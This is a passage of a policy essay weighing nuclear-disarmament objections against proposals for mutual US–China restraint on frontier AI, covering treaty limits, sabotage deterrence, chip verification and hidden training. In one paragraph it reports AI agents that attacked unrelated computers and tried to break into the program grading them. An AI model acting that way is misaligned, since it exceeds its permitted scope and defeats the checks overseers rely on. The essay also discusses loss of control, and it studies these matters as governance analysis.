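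Glaser prefers another option, a small, well-protected arsenal of between many tens of warheads and a couple of hundred for the United States. If a crisis is no more likely to go nuclear than it is today, but the war kills 100 million people, the expected toll is 1 million, the same as in the hopeful version of zero. A state with a hundred warheads also has much less to fear from a rival that rebuilds a few weeks sooner than a disarmed state would. All of this assumes, as with any small force, that the warheads could survive a first strike.

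Glaser adds a political argument. Great powers friendly enough to disarm safely would be at little risk of nuclear war, so disarming would gain them little. It might even make their friendship more fragile, because states without weapons would have to treat every small quarrel as a possible reason to start rebuilding, while states with secure forces could let it pass. An abolitionist can answer that friendship doesn't prevent accidents, and that a government may be friendly for thirty years and then change. But the chance of such a change is also why Schelling wants a better fallback than a mobilization plan.

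## Proposals for AI restraint, and the objections about goals, conditions and peace

Nuclear zero would take away weapons that states already have. Proposals to restrain AI would have states stop before anyone builds artificial superintelligence, the technology their supporters fear most. This is AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, and several companies are trying to build it. The proposals would slow or stop them by limiting frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

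Under deep mutual AI restraint, rival powers would keep frontier AI development far below what they could achieve, each on condition that the other does the same. Brown and Deutch, the French officials and Waltz were arguing about nuclear weapons, so applying their objections to AI is an inference. Some advocates of AI restraint, however, make the comparison with nuclear weapons themselves.

### Three proposals

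The deepest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned for years that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The treaty counts the arithmetic operations that go into training a model, a rough measure of its scale, and sets these limits:

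- nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations;
- anyone who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs approval and has to accept monitoring;
- smaller training runs need neither;
- nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities.

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed, they would take about two weeks to perform 10²² operations and four years to perform 10²⁴.

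Companies had already trained models well beyond these limits when Scher and colleagues wrote. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the treaty would allow, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times as many. People could keep using existing models under the treaty, but they could not train new ones on that scale.

The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 within the limit after about fifteen months. In support of the ban, Scher and colleagues cite governments' experience of restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research.

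Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants something much milder. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, but that progress would "still seem fast". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as hoping to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. He would place independent evaluators inside every frontier company, then have companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and then try to coordinate with China.

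According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, Amodei describes four levels of coordination with China. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, and the highest is a full pause. A level in between would set a speed limit on AI systems that improve their own successors. He compares this limit to SALT, the Soviet-American talks that capped missile numbers in the 1970s.

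The mildest proposal is the letter "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published on 28 July 2026. The signatories asked the American government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

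Only MIRI's treaty is clearly deep mutual restraint on AI. Amodei's highest level would qualify if both countries accepted it, but the rest of his plan would delay progress by a year or two and is partly meant to keep China behind. The letter sets no limits, although a deep agreement would need the tools it requests. MIRI has drafted the treaty it wants, while Amodei and the letter's signatories concentrate on the next few steps. Global Zero and the four American statesmen differed in much the same way.

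### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

On 25 September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the United States and China established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because Donald Trump dislikes the term AI, while the Chinese government calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements). In a speech on 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

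Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. The understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication to ensure that AI always remains under human control.

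None of this limits how capable either country's AI may become. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the relationship allows (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

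### Would a rival slow down if the leader did?

Brown and Deutch argued that a smaller American arsenal would not persuade a state seeking the bomb to stop. The evidence on such states mostly supported them. But a country that is behind in AI depends on the leading country in ways that North Korea never depended on the American arsenal.

One reason is that it can copy the leader. Developers learn from the leader's published methods, and they can train a cheaper model on a better one's answers. This is called distillation, and it has no equivalent for nuclear warheads. Amodei wants "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations" (quoted in Willison 2026).

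The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so the estimate also roughly indicates how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. If copying is much of the reason the gap is so small, a leader that slows down will eventually slow its followers too.

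The opposing view is that rivals would catch up. Scher and colleagues, who strongly favor a halt, think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

A simple example shows that both effects can be real. Suppose the leader stops completely while its rival is seven months behind. The rival advances at its normal pace until it catches up, and then at half that pace because it has nobody left to copy. After two years, it is eight and a half months past the point where the leader stopped. Without the pause, it would have been seventeen months past that point, so the pause has halved the rival's progress beyond it, but the rival is now in the lead. If the leader only halves its own speed and the rival keeps to its normal pace, the rival catches up after fourteen months.

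The most important question here is how fast the rival would advance after catching up, and nobody knows the answer. China has capable researchers of its own, which suggests it would advance quickly, but Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, which would slow it down.

The leader also gives its rivals a reason to hurry. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence induces others to race. McGuire makes the related point that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. If the leader slowed down, a follower that was racing out of fear might be relieved, but one that wanted to win would see an opportunity.

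A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, models this choice as a two-player game. The result depends on the gap between the players, how much the winner gains, how much each would lose if AI escaped control, and whether the prize exists at all. Depending on those values, both players pause, both race, both want to pause but fear that the other will not, or the leader pauses while the follower sprints. In the last case, the follower stops sprinting if it comes to believe that it would lose more in a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is cut.

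Brown and Deutch also thought that states change course when they see their own security differently. But restraint by the leader in AI might help to change how rivals see theirs. If a company or government gives up a valuable lead because it fears its own technology, that is some evidence that the technology is dangerous. The strength of this evidence depends on whether rivals believe that fear is the motive. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony".

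Amodei's plan makes that reading easier, because he wants the United States to slow down while also restricting China's access to chips and stopping its companies from copying. These aims are compatible if the purpose is to slow down without losing the lead, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the plan is meant to restrain China and keep America ahead. Brown and Deutch warned that a distant goal would distort near-term decisions, whereas the danger here is that near-term decisions, such as restricting chips, will make the goal less believable.

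Their objection is therefore a good one against a unilateral American pause. It is much weaker against mutual restraint, where each side slows only if the other does, and where the leader's choices affect the follower more directly than nuclear cuts did. It is weaker still against the letter, since working on the tools for a future slowdown requires little sacrifice and does not reduce anyone's lead.

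### Must political trust come first?

The French argued that states should remove the threats between them before they remove the weapons. Relations between Washington and Beijing have warmed, but the two governments still don't trust each other. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, denied in early December that the United States wanted to strangle China or change its regime, but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. Officers from the two countries had met twice in November, in Washington to discuss crisis communications and in Shanghai to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. Rivals can evidently reduce some risks while still planning to fight each other.

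Scher and colleagues designed their treaty for governments that distrust each other. Each power would gather its own evidence about the other, and the two would start with transparency and confidence-building before working up to the full limits. This resembles the approach of Perkovich and colleagues and shares the weakness they acknowledged, which is that a rival may exploit a first step instead of reciprocating.

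Two differences make the French objection less forceful for AI than for nuclear weapons. First, France would have to give up a deterrent it has already paid for, while an AI agreement would leave existing models in use and stop governments from acquiring something nobody has yet. Second, French missiles are dangerous mainly to France's enemies, whereas an AI system that escaped its builders' control could be dangerous to everyone. Even governments that hate each other can want to avoid that, provided both believe it could happen.

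The insurance argument partly applies to AI. A government cannot rule out that it will one day need far better AI, perhaps against a disease or a new kind of cyberattack, and it may not want to wait for a foreign council to agree. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving safety problems and governments had strong controls on misuse. Those conditions are more specific than the French idea of a safer world, but people could still disagree endlessly about whether they have been met.

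### Who has to join, and on what terms?

Abolishing nuclear weapons would require every nuclear-armed state to give up its last weapons, because a single holdout would have a monopoly. An AI agreement could start with fewer members. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. That is a short time for diplomacy, but the two powers could use it to try to recruit other states while still well ahead of them. They would first offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, then sanction states that refused. If a state still tried to build superintelligence, they might disrupt its work by other means.

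France or India might not see this as an offer between equals, because the United States and China would be the first members of the council that ran the treaty and could decide whom to add. India has stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises only five nuclear powers, and an AI treaty run at first by two countries would be even more exclusive.

The training limit would be the same for everyone, but American companies would keep models that they had trained with far more computation than the treaty allows. A country without such models could never train its own and would have to rent or download one. Open-weight models would help, because their owners cannot easily take them back, but access to the best closed models could be cut off. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the US Commerce Department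 ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns. That order gives allies reason to doubt a promise of access. A French official could respond with the same case for independence that once helped to justify France's bomb.

China could object for the same reason, though less strongly. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. A Chinese negotiator might reply that a halt preserves that lead, since the United States would keep the better models and has more of the best chips. A halt would preserve today's ranking of models, but American companies would lose the further lead they expect to gain from their chips, and Washington presumably values that further lead most.

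The French objection therefore applies to AI in a changed form. Countries need less political trust to start, because the first steps leave existing systems alone and address a danger that rivals may share. But their rank matters more than it does in nuclear disarmament, because the weaker powers would give up the chance to catch up. An agreement could reduce this problem by guaranteeing access that no single government could withdraw, or by giving other countries seats on the council from the beginning. Scher and colleagues, however, would keep the council small so that it could change the rules quickly as the technology changed.

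### Is there an AI peace to lose?

Waltz feared that abolition would remove the cause of a long peace. His argument applies only if there has been such a peace and there is reason to think the weapons produced it. Neither condition holds for frontier AI, because the models are only a few years old, the great powers were not fighting one another before the models existed, and nuclear weapons already deterred a major war. An agreement to limit AI would leave nuclear weapons in place.

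Waltz credited peace to each side's ability to destroy the other, not to one side's superiority, so his argument does not support the claim that an American lead in AI keeps the peace by making China cautious. Bessent comes close to that claim when he says that the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks is for American companies to stay ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026) asks how a small advantage in models becomes military domination, and how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. If the Chinese government believed it was about to lose any ability to resist, it might act before that happened.

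Advanced AI may threaten the peace that Waltz described. Scher and colleagues list among its risks "capabilities that undermine strategic deterrence and incentivize first strikes". For example, if AI helped one country find a rival's submarines, or stop an order to retaliate from reaching them, the rival could no longer count on its second-strike capability. Nobody has shown that AI can do either, and navies would respond with countermeasures. But someone who agrees with Waltz about nuclear weapons has a reason to support limits on AI, at least on the military uses that could make those weapons vulnerable.

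### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is the nearest thing to a Waltzian theory of AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They named it after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which both superpowers had a second-strike capability.

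Their argument begins with a state that is close to dominating the world through AI. If it succeeds, its rivals will be at its mercy, and if it loses control of its AI, they may die along with it. Either way, they have a strong reason to stop it. They could spy on its laboratories, secretly corrupt a training run, launch open cyberattacks on its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. Because every state expects this, none makes an all-out bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought the leading AI powers were already in this position, and that governments could make it more stable by agreeing on how sabotage would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

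Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, criticised the comparison the same month in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation against a nuclear attack, which everyone can recognise. Under MAIM, a government would have to strike a rival that had attacked nobody, after judging how close that rival was to dominance and whether sabotage would work. If it judged wrongly, it might start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

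Sabotage also gains the rival only limited time. Suppose the rival is seven months behind, as Epoch's average suggests, and delays the leader by three. The leader is still four months ahead, and now knows where its defences are weak. The rival would have to attack repeatedly, with a growing risk of war, or do enough damage the first time to close the whole gap. The Israeli and American campaigns against Iran's nuclear programme had a similar problem, since the two countries attacked again the following year.

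Later writers have tried to repair the theory. David Abecassis, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, argued in 2025 that deterrence would need limits that are clearer than a bid for dominance and that apply earlier. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to the critics that deterrence has always worked with some uncertainty about where the line is, and that rivals could draw it at fully automated AI research. Full automation would be easier to recognise than a bid for dominance, but companies are automating research gradually, so rivals would still have to decide how much automation to tolerate. A government would also have to believe that its rival would bomb a data centre if the line were crossed.

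MAIM does not seem to rescue Waltz's objection. If anything deters a bid for AI dominance today, it is the ability to sabotage data centres, and countries would keep that ability under an agreement. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty includes disruption as a last resort if one side violates limits that both had accepted, which is better than each side having to guess what its rival will tolerate.

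### Is second place good enough?

Waltz thought a small, protected nuclear arsenal was enough to deter a country with a much larger one. No one has demonstrated an equivalent for frontier AI. We do not know whether a country with the second-best AI could hold off an attack by the country with the best, or retaliate after one.

American leaders often talk as though the winner of the AI race would take everything. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Bessent said that if China led, "nothing else would matter", according to The New Indian Express. In the Leuven model, such beliefs set the winner's gain at its maximum, which leaves the least room for an agreement that both sides would find sensible and gives the follower the strongest reason for sabotage.

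The evidence so far does not show that leading in AI lets a country dictate terms to its rivals. The United States has led for several years and has not been able to do this to China. Future systems may be different, but a country that fell behind would still have its nuclear weapons unless AI had disabled them. If second place is safe enough, governments can accept limits without much fear, though they also have less to gain from them. If second place is dangerous, they would gain a great deal from an agreement but would also greatly fear the other side breaking it.

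### What if the builders lose control?

Scher and colleagues think that a superintelligence built with today's methods might pursue its own aims, because developers train models through automated processes and cannot set their goals directly. A nuclear warhead may go off by accident, but it has no aims. If Scher and colleagues are right, whoever builds superintelligence first may be harmed along with everyone else, so a government has less reason to cheat on an AI agreement than on a nuclear one.

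Some invented values show how much less. Mutual restraint counts as zero, and winning the race alone and keeping control counts as a gain of one. The chance that the winner loses control is *r*, and the harm if that happens is *k*, in the same units. Racing alone is worthwhile on average only if (1 − *r*) is greater than *rk*. If *r* is 10 per cent, a catastrophe would have to be less than nine times as bad as winning is good. If *r* is 1 per cent, it would have to be less than 99 times as bad. Even a 1 per cent risk may be unacceptable to someone who expects a catastrophe to mean human extinction, though someone who expects only an expensive accident may race at either level of risk.

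There is some evidence of the danger. In July 2026 agents built by OpenAI attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months, a slightly more capable swarm with the same faults could take over large numbers of computers across the internet. Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are.

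Sceptics have good replies. Alberto points out that one could read the July attack as ordinary negligence by the industry. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so arguments about how one would behave extrapolate from much weaker systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society slowly enough for people to adapt, and that ordinary methods of controlling machines are more promising than bans. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at everything. That share is remarkably high, but most of the researchers put the chance lower.

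Amodei (2026) disagrees with MIRI about how far the danger depends on what developers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that careful choices can change the odds of disaster, and rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds. On that view, time to work carefully is valuable, but a halt of several decades is excessive. If the sceptics are right, even the shorter delay could lead to deaths that better medicine would have prevented.

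The governments can act without settling this argument, but they do have to reach similar conclusions. If Beijing thinks the chance of losing control of AI is 10 per cent and Washington thinks it is close to zero, the danger will restrain only Beijing. Trump has called fear of AI a "hoax". Xi says that AI must always remain under human control, but China is also trying to catch up. Neither has said how large he thinks the risk is.

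## Hidden AI work and the race to resume

Suppose the United States and China came to fear superintelligence equally and signed a treaty to halt its development. Each would still worry that the other was continuing in secret, as Waltz expected of nuclear states, or that it would openly resume in a crisis, as Schelling expected. Both dangers depend on how much of the AI industry would survive a halt, and most proposals would leave nearly all of it in place.

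### What a halt would leave behind

A disarmed nuclear state would have closed its weapons plants, but under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI, companies would keep their data centres running so that people could go on using existing models. The chips that run those models can generally also train new ones. A comparable nuclear treaty would ban bombs but let every enrichment plant keep making reactor fuel, which is roughly what the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets its non-nuclear members do under inspection.

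| What survives | Nearest nuclear counterpart | Hiding it | Destroying it | Rebuilding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Fissile material | Easy in hundreds, hard in tens of thousands | Easy to verify for chips that a state declares | Years, if inspectors watch the few factories |
| Data centres | Enrichment and weapons plants | Hard for large ones | Easy to verify, but it ends permitted uses too | Months to years |
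| Model weights | Finished warheads | Very easy | Impossible to verify | Months, if the chips and methods survive |
| Trained staff | Weapons designers | Hard for hundreds of people, easier for twenty | Not possible, though a ban would move people to other work | Years |
| Published methods | The physics of the bomb | Already public | Impossible | Unnecessary |

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Like a finished warhead, they are ready for immediate use. But a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and an official can copy them without removing the original. Although a government can prove that it has dismantled a particular warhead, it can't prove that it has deleted its last copy of a model. A copy is useless without chips, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training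 one.

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people do work relevant to frontier AI. Their skills would fade during a long halt, as weapons designers' skills do, but a model that could do AI research would keep its skills as long as somebody kept the file. The decline of idle laboratories, which worried Reppy and Kelleher in the nuclear case, would therefore matter less for AI.

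### How large could a secret project be?

New chips are the easiest thing to control. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. They think inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that nobody can build a secret factory for such chips today. Iran, by contrast, could build its own enrichment plant under a mountain.

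If inspectors control the chip supply, they have to find the hidden chips only once, when the treaty begins, but that is still a large task. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had linked only 15 per cent of the chips to particular buildings. They expect further work to leave about a million chips, or 5 per cent of the total, unaccounted for. The gap in the American plutonium audit of 2009 was about 2.5 per cent. Many of the missing chips probably belong to small firms that nobody has identified, and governments could trace more of them by demanding sales records. But a million chips would be enough for a thousand hidden clusters of a thousand chips each.

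Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police look for hidden data centres by combining supply-chain records, compulsory declarations, electricity use, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Satellites can find big sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on such a small building. One automated classifier of satellite images found every test site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. But a site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Electricity records don't help much, because a steady 10-megawatt load could also come from a factory or a cryptocurrency mine.

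These figures are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might be able to hide between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, although the upper end would be difficult. They also acknowledge that they based their estimate of what satellites can find on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Running at half their peak speed, 1,000 H100s would take 23 days to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's treaty, and about three months to match the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. In those three months, 10,000 H100s could perform forty times the number of operations allowed. Inspectors therefore can't reliably enforce the limit against a state that has already hidden a few thousand chips.

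### Watching the chips that states declare

A cheat might instead misuse chips that inspectors know about. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification, each of which might establish compliance by itself:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use;
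- protected channels for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

After reviewing the literature and interviewing 18 experts, they concluded that states could eventually verify rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months. They were much less confident about what states could do in 2025. A cheat could probably get around the three technical layers until engineers had made substantial progress, and precise monitoring might require millions of devices, one for every chip. The research funding they listed was small, with $4.1 million granted in 2024 for one family of designs and between $2 million and $10 million more expected for related work.

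Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared chips, because if inspectors can't tell what a data centre is doing, they can have its power cut. The MIRI draft also starts with a crude method, giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips while engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring. A switched-off data centre is much easier to check than a warhead, whose design the owner has to keep secret from the inspector.

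The three layers that rely on people need little preparation. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each person in a secret project had a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 287 people would have about a 25 per cent chance of exposure that year, and one with 20 people about 2 per cent. AI is making the smaller team more plausible. Scher notes that once AI can do most AI research, a secret project will need computing power but hardly any experts. So the layers that governments could use soonest may become less effective while engineers are still developing the technical ones.

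### Research on eight chips

Small experiments are harder to find than training runs. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. The MIRI treaty lets people keep up to sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities, so its chip controls would miss such experiments by design. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

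But a good result on eight chips may not carry over to large training runs. Engineers report that many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones. Other ideas show their value only at scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which improved efficiency by 10 to 50 times in large training runs. A secret team could collect promising ideas without learning which ones work at scale. To find out, it would need a monitored data centre, where inspectors reviewing the code might notice an unfamiliar or hidden method.

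Scher considers hidden data centres the hardest problem. He lists 28 ways to check or support a research ban, and thinks governments could easily set up whistleblower schemes, interviews and ordinary intelligence gathering. Monitoring what chips are doing still needs a lot of development. He is uncertain how well the measures would work together. He guesses informally that making the research a crime would reduce the effort put into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level.

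### How better methods erode a fixed limit

A limit on computation holds AI back only while dangerous abilities need more computation than the limit allows. If better methods cut the required computation to a third each year, a training run that takes 100 units today will take about 11 in two years, or 1 if they cut it to a tenth each year.

Nobody knows the rate precisely. The estimate that Scher and colleagues used, threefold a year, covers 2012 to 2023. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 to 50, and about ninefold on a second measure. The range is wide because they had to use three families of Meta's Llama models to infer how much extra computation improves ability. One family implied progress of about 20-fold a year, and the other two implied four- or fivefold.

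MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found rates of 16 to 60 times a year, depending on how its author combined the data. He expected a rate of about 20 over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. His figures measure how quickly developers catch up with an ability that someone else has already reached, so they are most relevant to a cheat trying to recreate an existing model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests a rate of several times a year, possibly ten or more, and warns that different assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

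| Computation needed falls each year by a factor of | A run needing 100 units needs, after one year | After two years | Years until a 1,000-chip project fits on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 11 | 3.8 |
| 6 | 17 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 1.7 | 0.03 | 1.0 |

If the computation needed for a given ability fell tenfold a year, governments could keep up by lowering the limit, but they would have to cut it from 10²⁴ operations to 10²² within two years. Sixteen chips can perform 10²² operations in two weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the limit falls, inspectors first lose the ability to find hidden sites. Wiesner expected nuclear inspections to become stricter as states approached zero weapons, but AI inspections would have to become stricter every year just to keep the same abilities out of reach.

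For this reason Baker and colleagues think states probably can't prevent any particular AI ability indefinitely. The group would use verification to gain time to build defences. MIRI wants a halt that might last decades, so its plan depends heavily on the research ban.

The ban could slow progress greatly, because all the estimates come from years when thousands of people were working on better methods. Suppose research effort fell to a tenth and progress slowed in proportion. A tenfold improvement each year would become a 1.26-fold one, and it would take eighteen years, rather than less than two, for a 1,000-chip project to fit on sixteen chips. That assumption is optimistic, because researchers often duplicate each other's work, so the remaining tenth might achieve more than a tenth of the progress. If progress slowed only to a third of its former pace, it would take about five and a half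 years. Epoch AI also suspects that most of the gains come from better training data, which people would go on collecting for permitted purposes. Scher thinks improvements in the data would be hard to detect.

### How much would hidden work matter?

Nitze judged missile inspections by whether they could detect cheating on a militarily significant scale. A state that secretly trained another DeepSeek-R1 would gain nothing, since anyone can download the original. To gain an advantage, it would have to train a model better than the best ones everyone had kept.

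Suppose the best of those took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and a cheat has 10,000 hidden H100s running at half speed. It would need 3.2 years to match that model with today's methods. It might finish sooner by waiting for better methods and then starting:

- if the need for computation falls tenfold each year, it finishes in about 1.3 years at best;
- if the need falls threefold, it finishes in about 2.1 years;
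- if a research ban holds the rate to 1.26, waiting doesn't help, and it still needs 3.2 years.

With 1,000 chips the three times are 2.3, 4.1 and 13 years. A longer project is more likely to be found because inspectors keep looking. If they have a 30 per cent chance of finding the project in any year, it has about a 63 per cent chance of staying hidden for 1.3 years and about a 1 per cent chance for 13 years.

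Hidden chips therefore take longer to become useful than hidden bombs, which work on the first day. A halt could hold for the first year or so even if some chips went undetected, and for much longer if the research ban worked.

There are two reasons to be more worried. First, when the treaty began, a company might already have trained a better model than any it had released, and a government could keep the weights on a drive that no inspector could find. The model would presumably be only slightly ahead of the others, and would not improve unless someone trained it further. Second, a government can use a superior model without revealing it. A secret bomb brings its owner no influence, but a secret model could help its owner break into foreign computers or design better weapons, and the victims might not know why they were falling behind.

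Waltz's objection therefore applies to AI, though not immediately. Inspectors probably can't prevent small violations. These would do little harm at first, but if methods kept improving at anything like their recent pace, a small violation would become serious within a few years.

### Starting again in a crisis

Schelling's objection does not depend on cheating. In a confrontation over Taiwan, for example, each government might fear that the other was about to resume AI work, and might want to resume first.

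The monopoly-window model gives a rough idea of what the first state to start would gain. Suppose each state needs 100 days to restart, with 10 days to prepare its declared data centres and 90 to train an AI model much better than any in use. A state that expels the inspectors alerts its rival perhaps within two days. For a hidden project, the table uses the 1.3 years from the example above, or 475 days.

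| Case | A needs | B needs | B notices after | A's lead | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chips, A expels the inspectors | 100 | 100 | 2 | 2 days | 98 days |
| Equal chips, A fools the monitors for two months | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 days | 40 days |
| A has three times as many chips and expels the inspectors | 100 | 280 | 2 | 182 days | 98 days |
| A uses hidden chips, B notices | 475 | 100 | 200 | none | 275 days |
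| A uses hidden chips, B does not notice | 475 | 100 | 475 or more | 100 days | none |

If two states have equal computing power, a state gains almost nothing by openly withdrawing from an agreement, because both restart from data centres that are already running. But American companies have more of the best chips, so a Chinese government that waited for proof that the US had resumed AI development could end up six months behind. It would therefore have a reason to resume at the first rumour, which is the behaviour Schelling feared. Glaser wanted disarmed nuclear states to have equal rebuilding times. The AI equivalent would be a treaty that gave each side a similar number of usable chips, which the US government would find very hard to accept.

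Rumours of hidden AI work would be common. Ho and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores could reveal a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulations, their method usually detected within two or three months when progress had doubled in speed, but it also reported an acceleration in 38 per cent of the cases where there was none. They suggest using it to flag cases for further investigation. Governments that treated such a signal as proof would often be responding to an acceleration that had not happened.

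The model exaggerates the danger in one way. AI improves by degrees, so a two-day lead in training might mean very little, whereas a state either has built a bomb or hasn't. Whether a lead of 60 or 180 days would be decisive depends on what the leading state could do with it.

### What is a short lead worth?

The worry is that AI will speed up AI research. Suppose one state finishes a new model 60 days before its rival finishes a similar one, and the model makes the first state's researchers ten times faster. In those 60 days, they will make as much progress as they would have made in 600 days without the model. If it makes them only 1.4 times faster, they will make 84 days' worth of progress.

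AI companies provide some evidence for the larger effect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing all their own code to using agents that write and edit whole files. It also warns that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports Anthropic's claim that its model Claude now writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the preview of its coding tool. It also shows code output per person rising eightfold by 2026.

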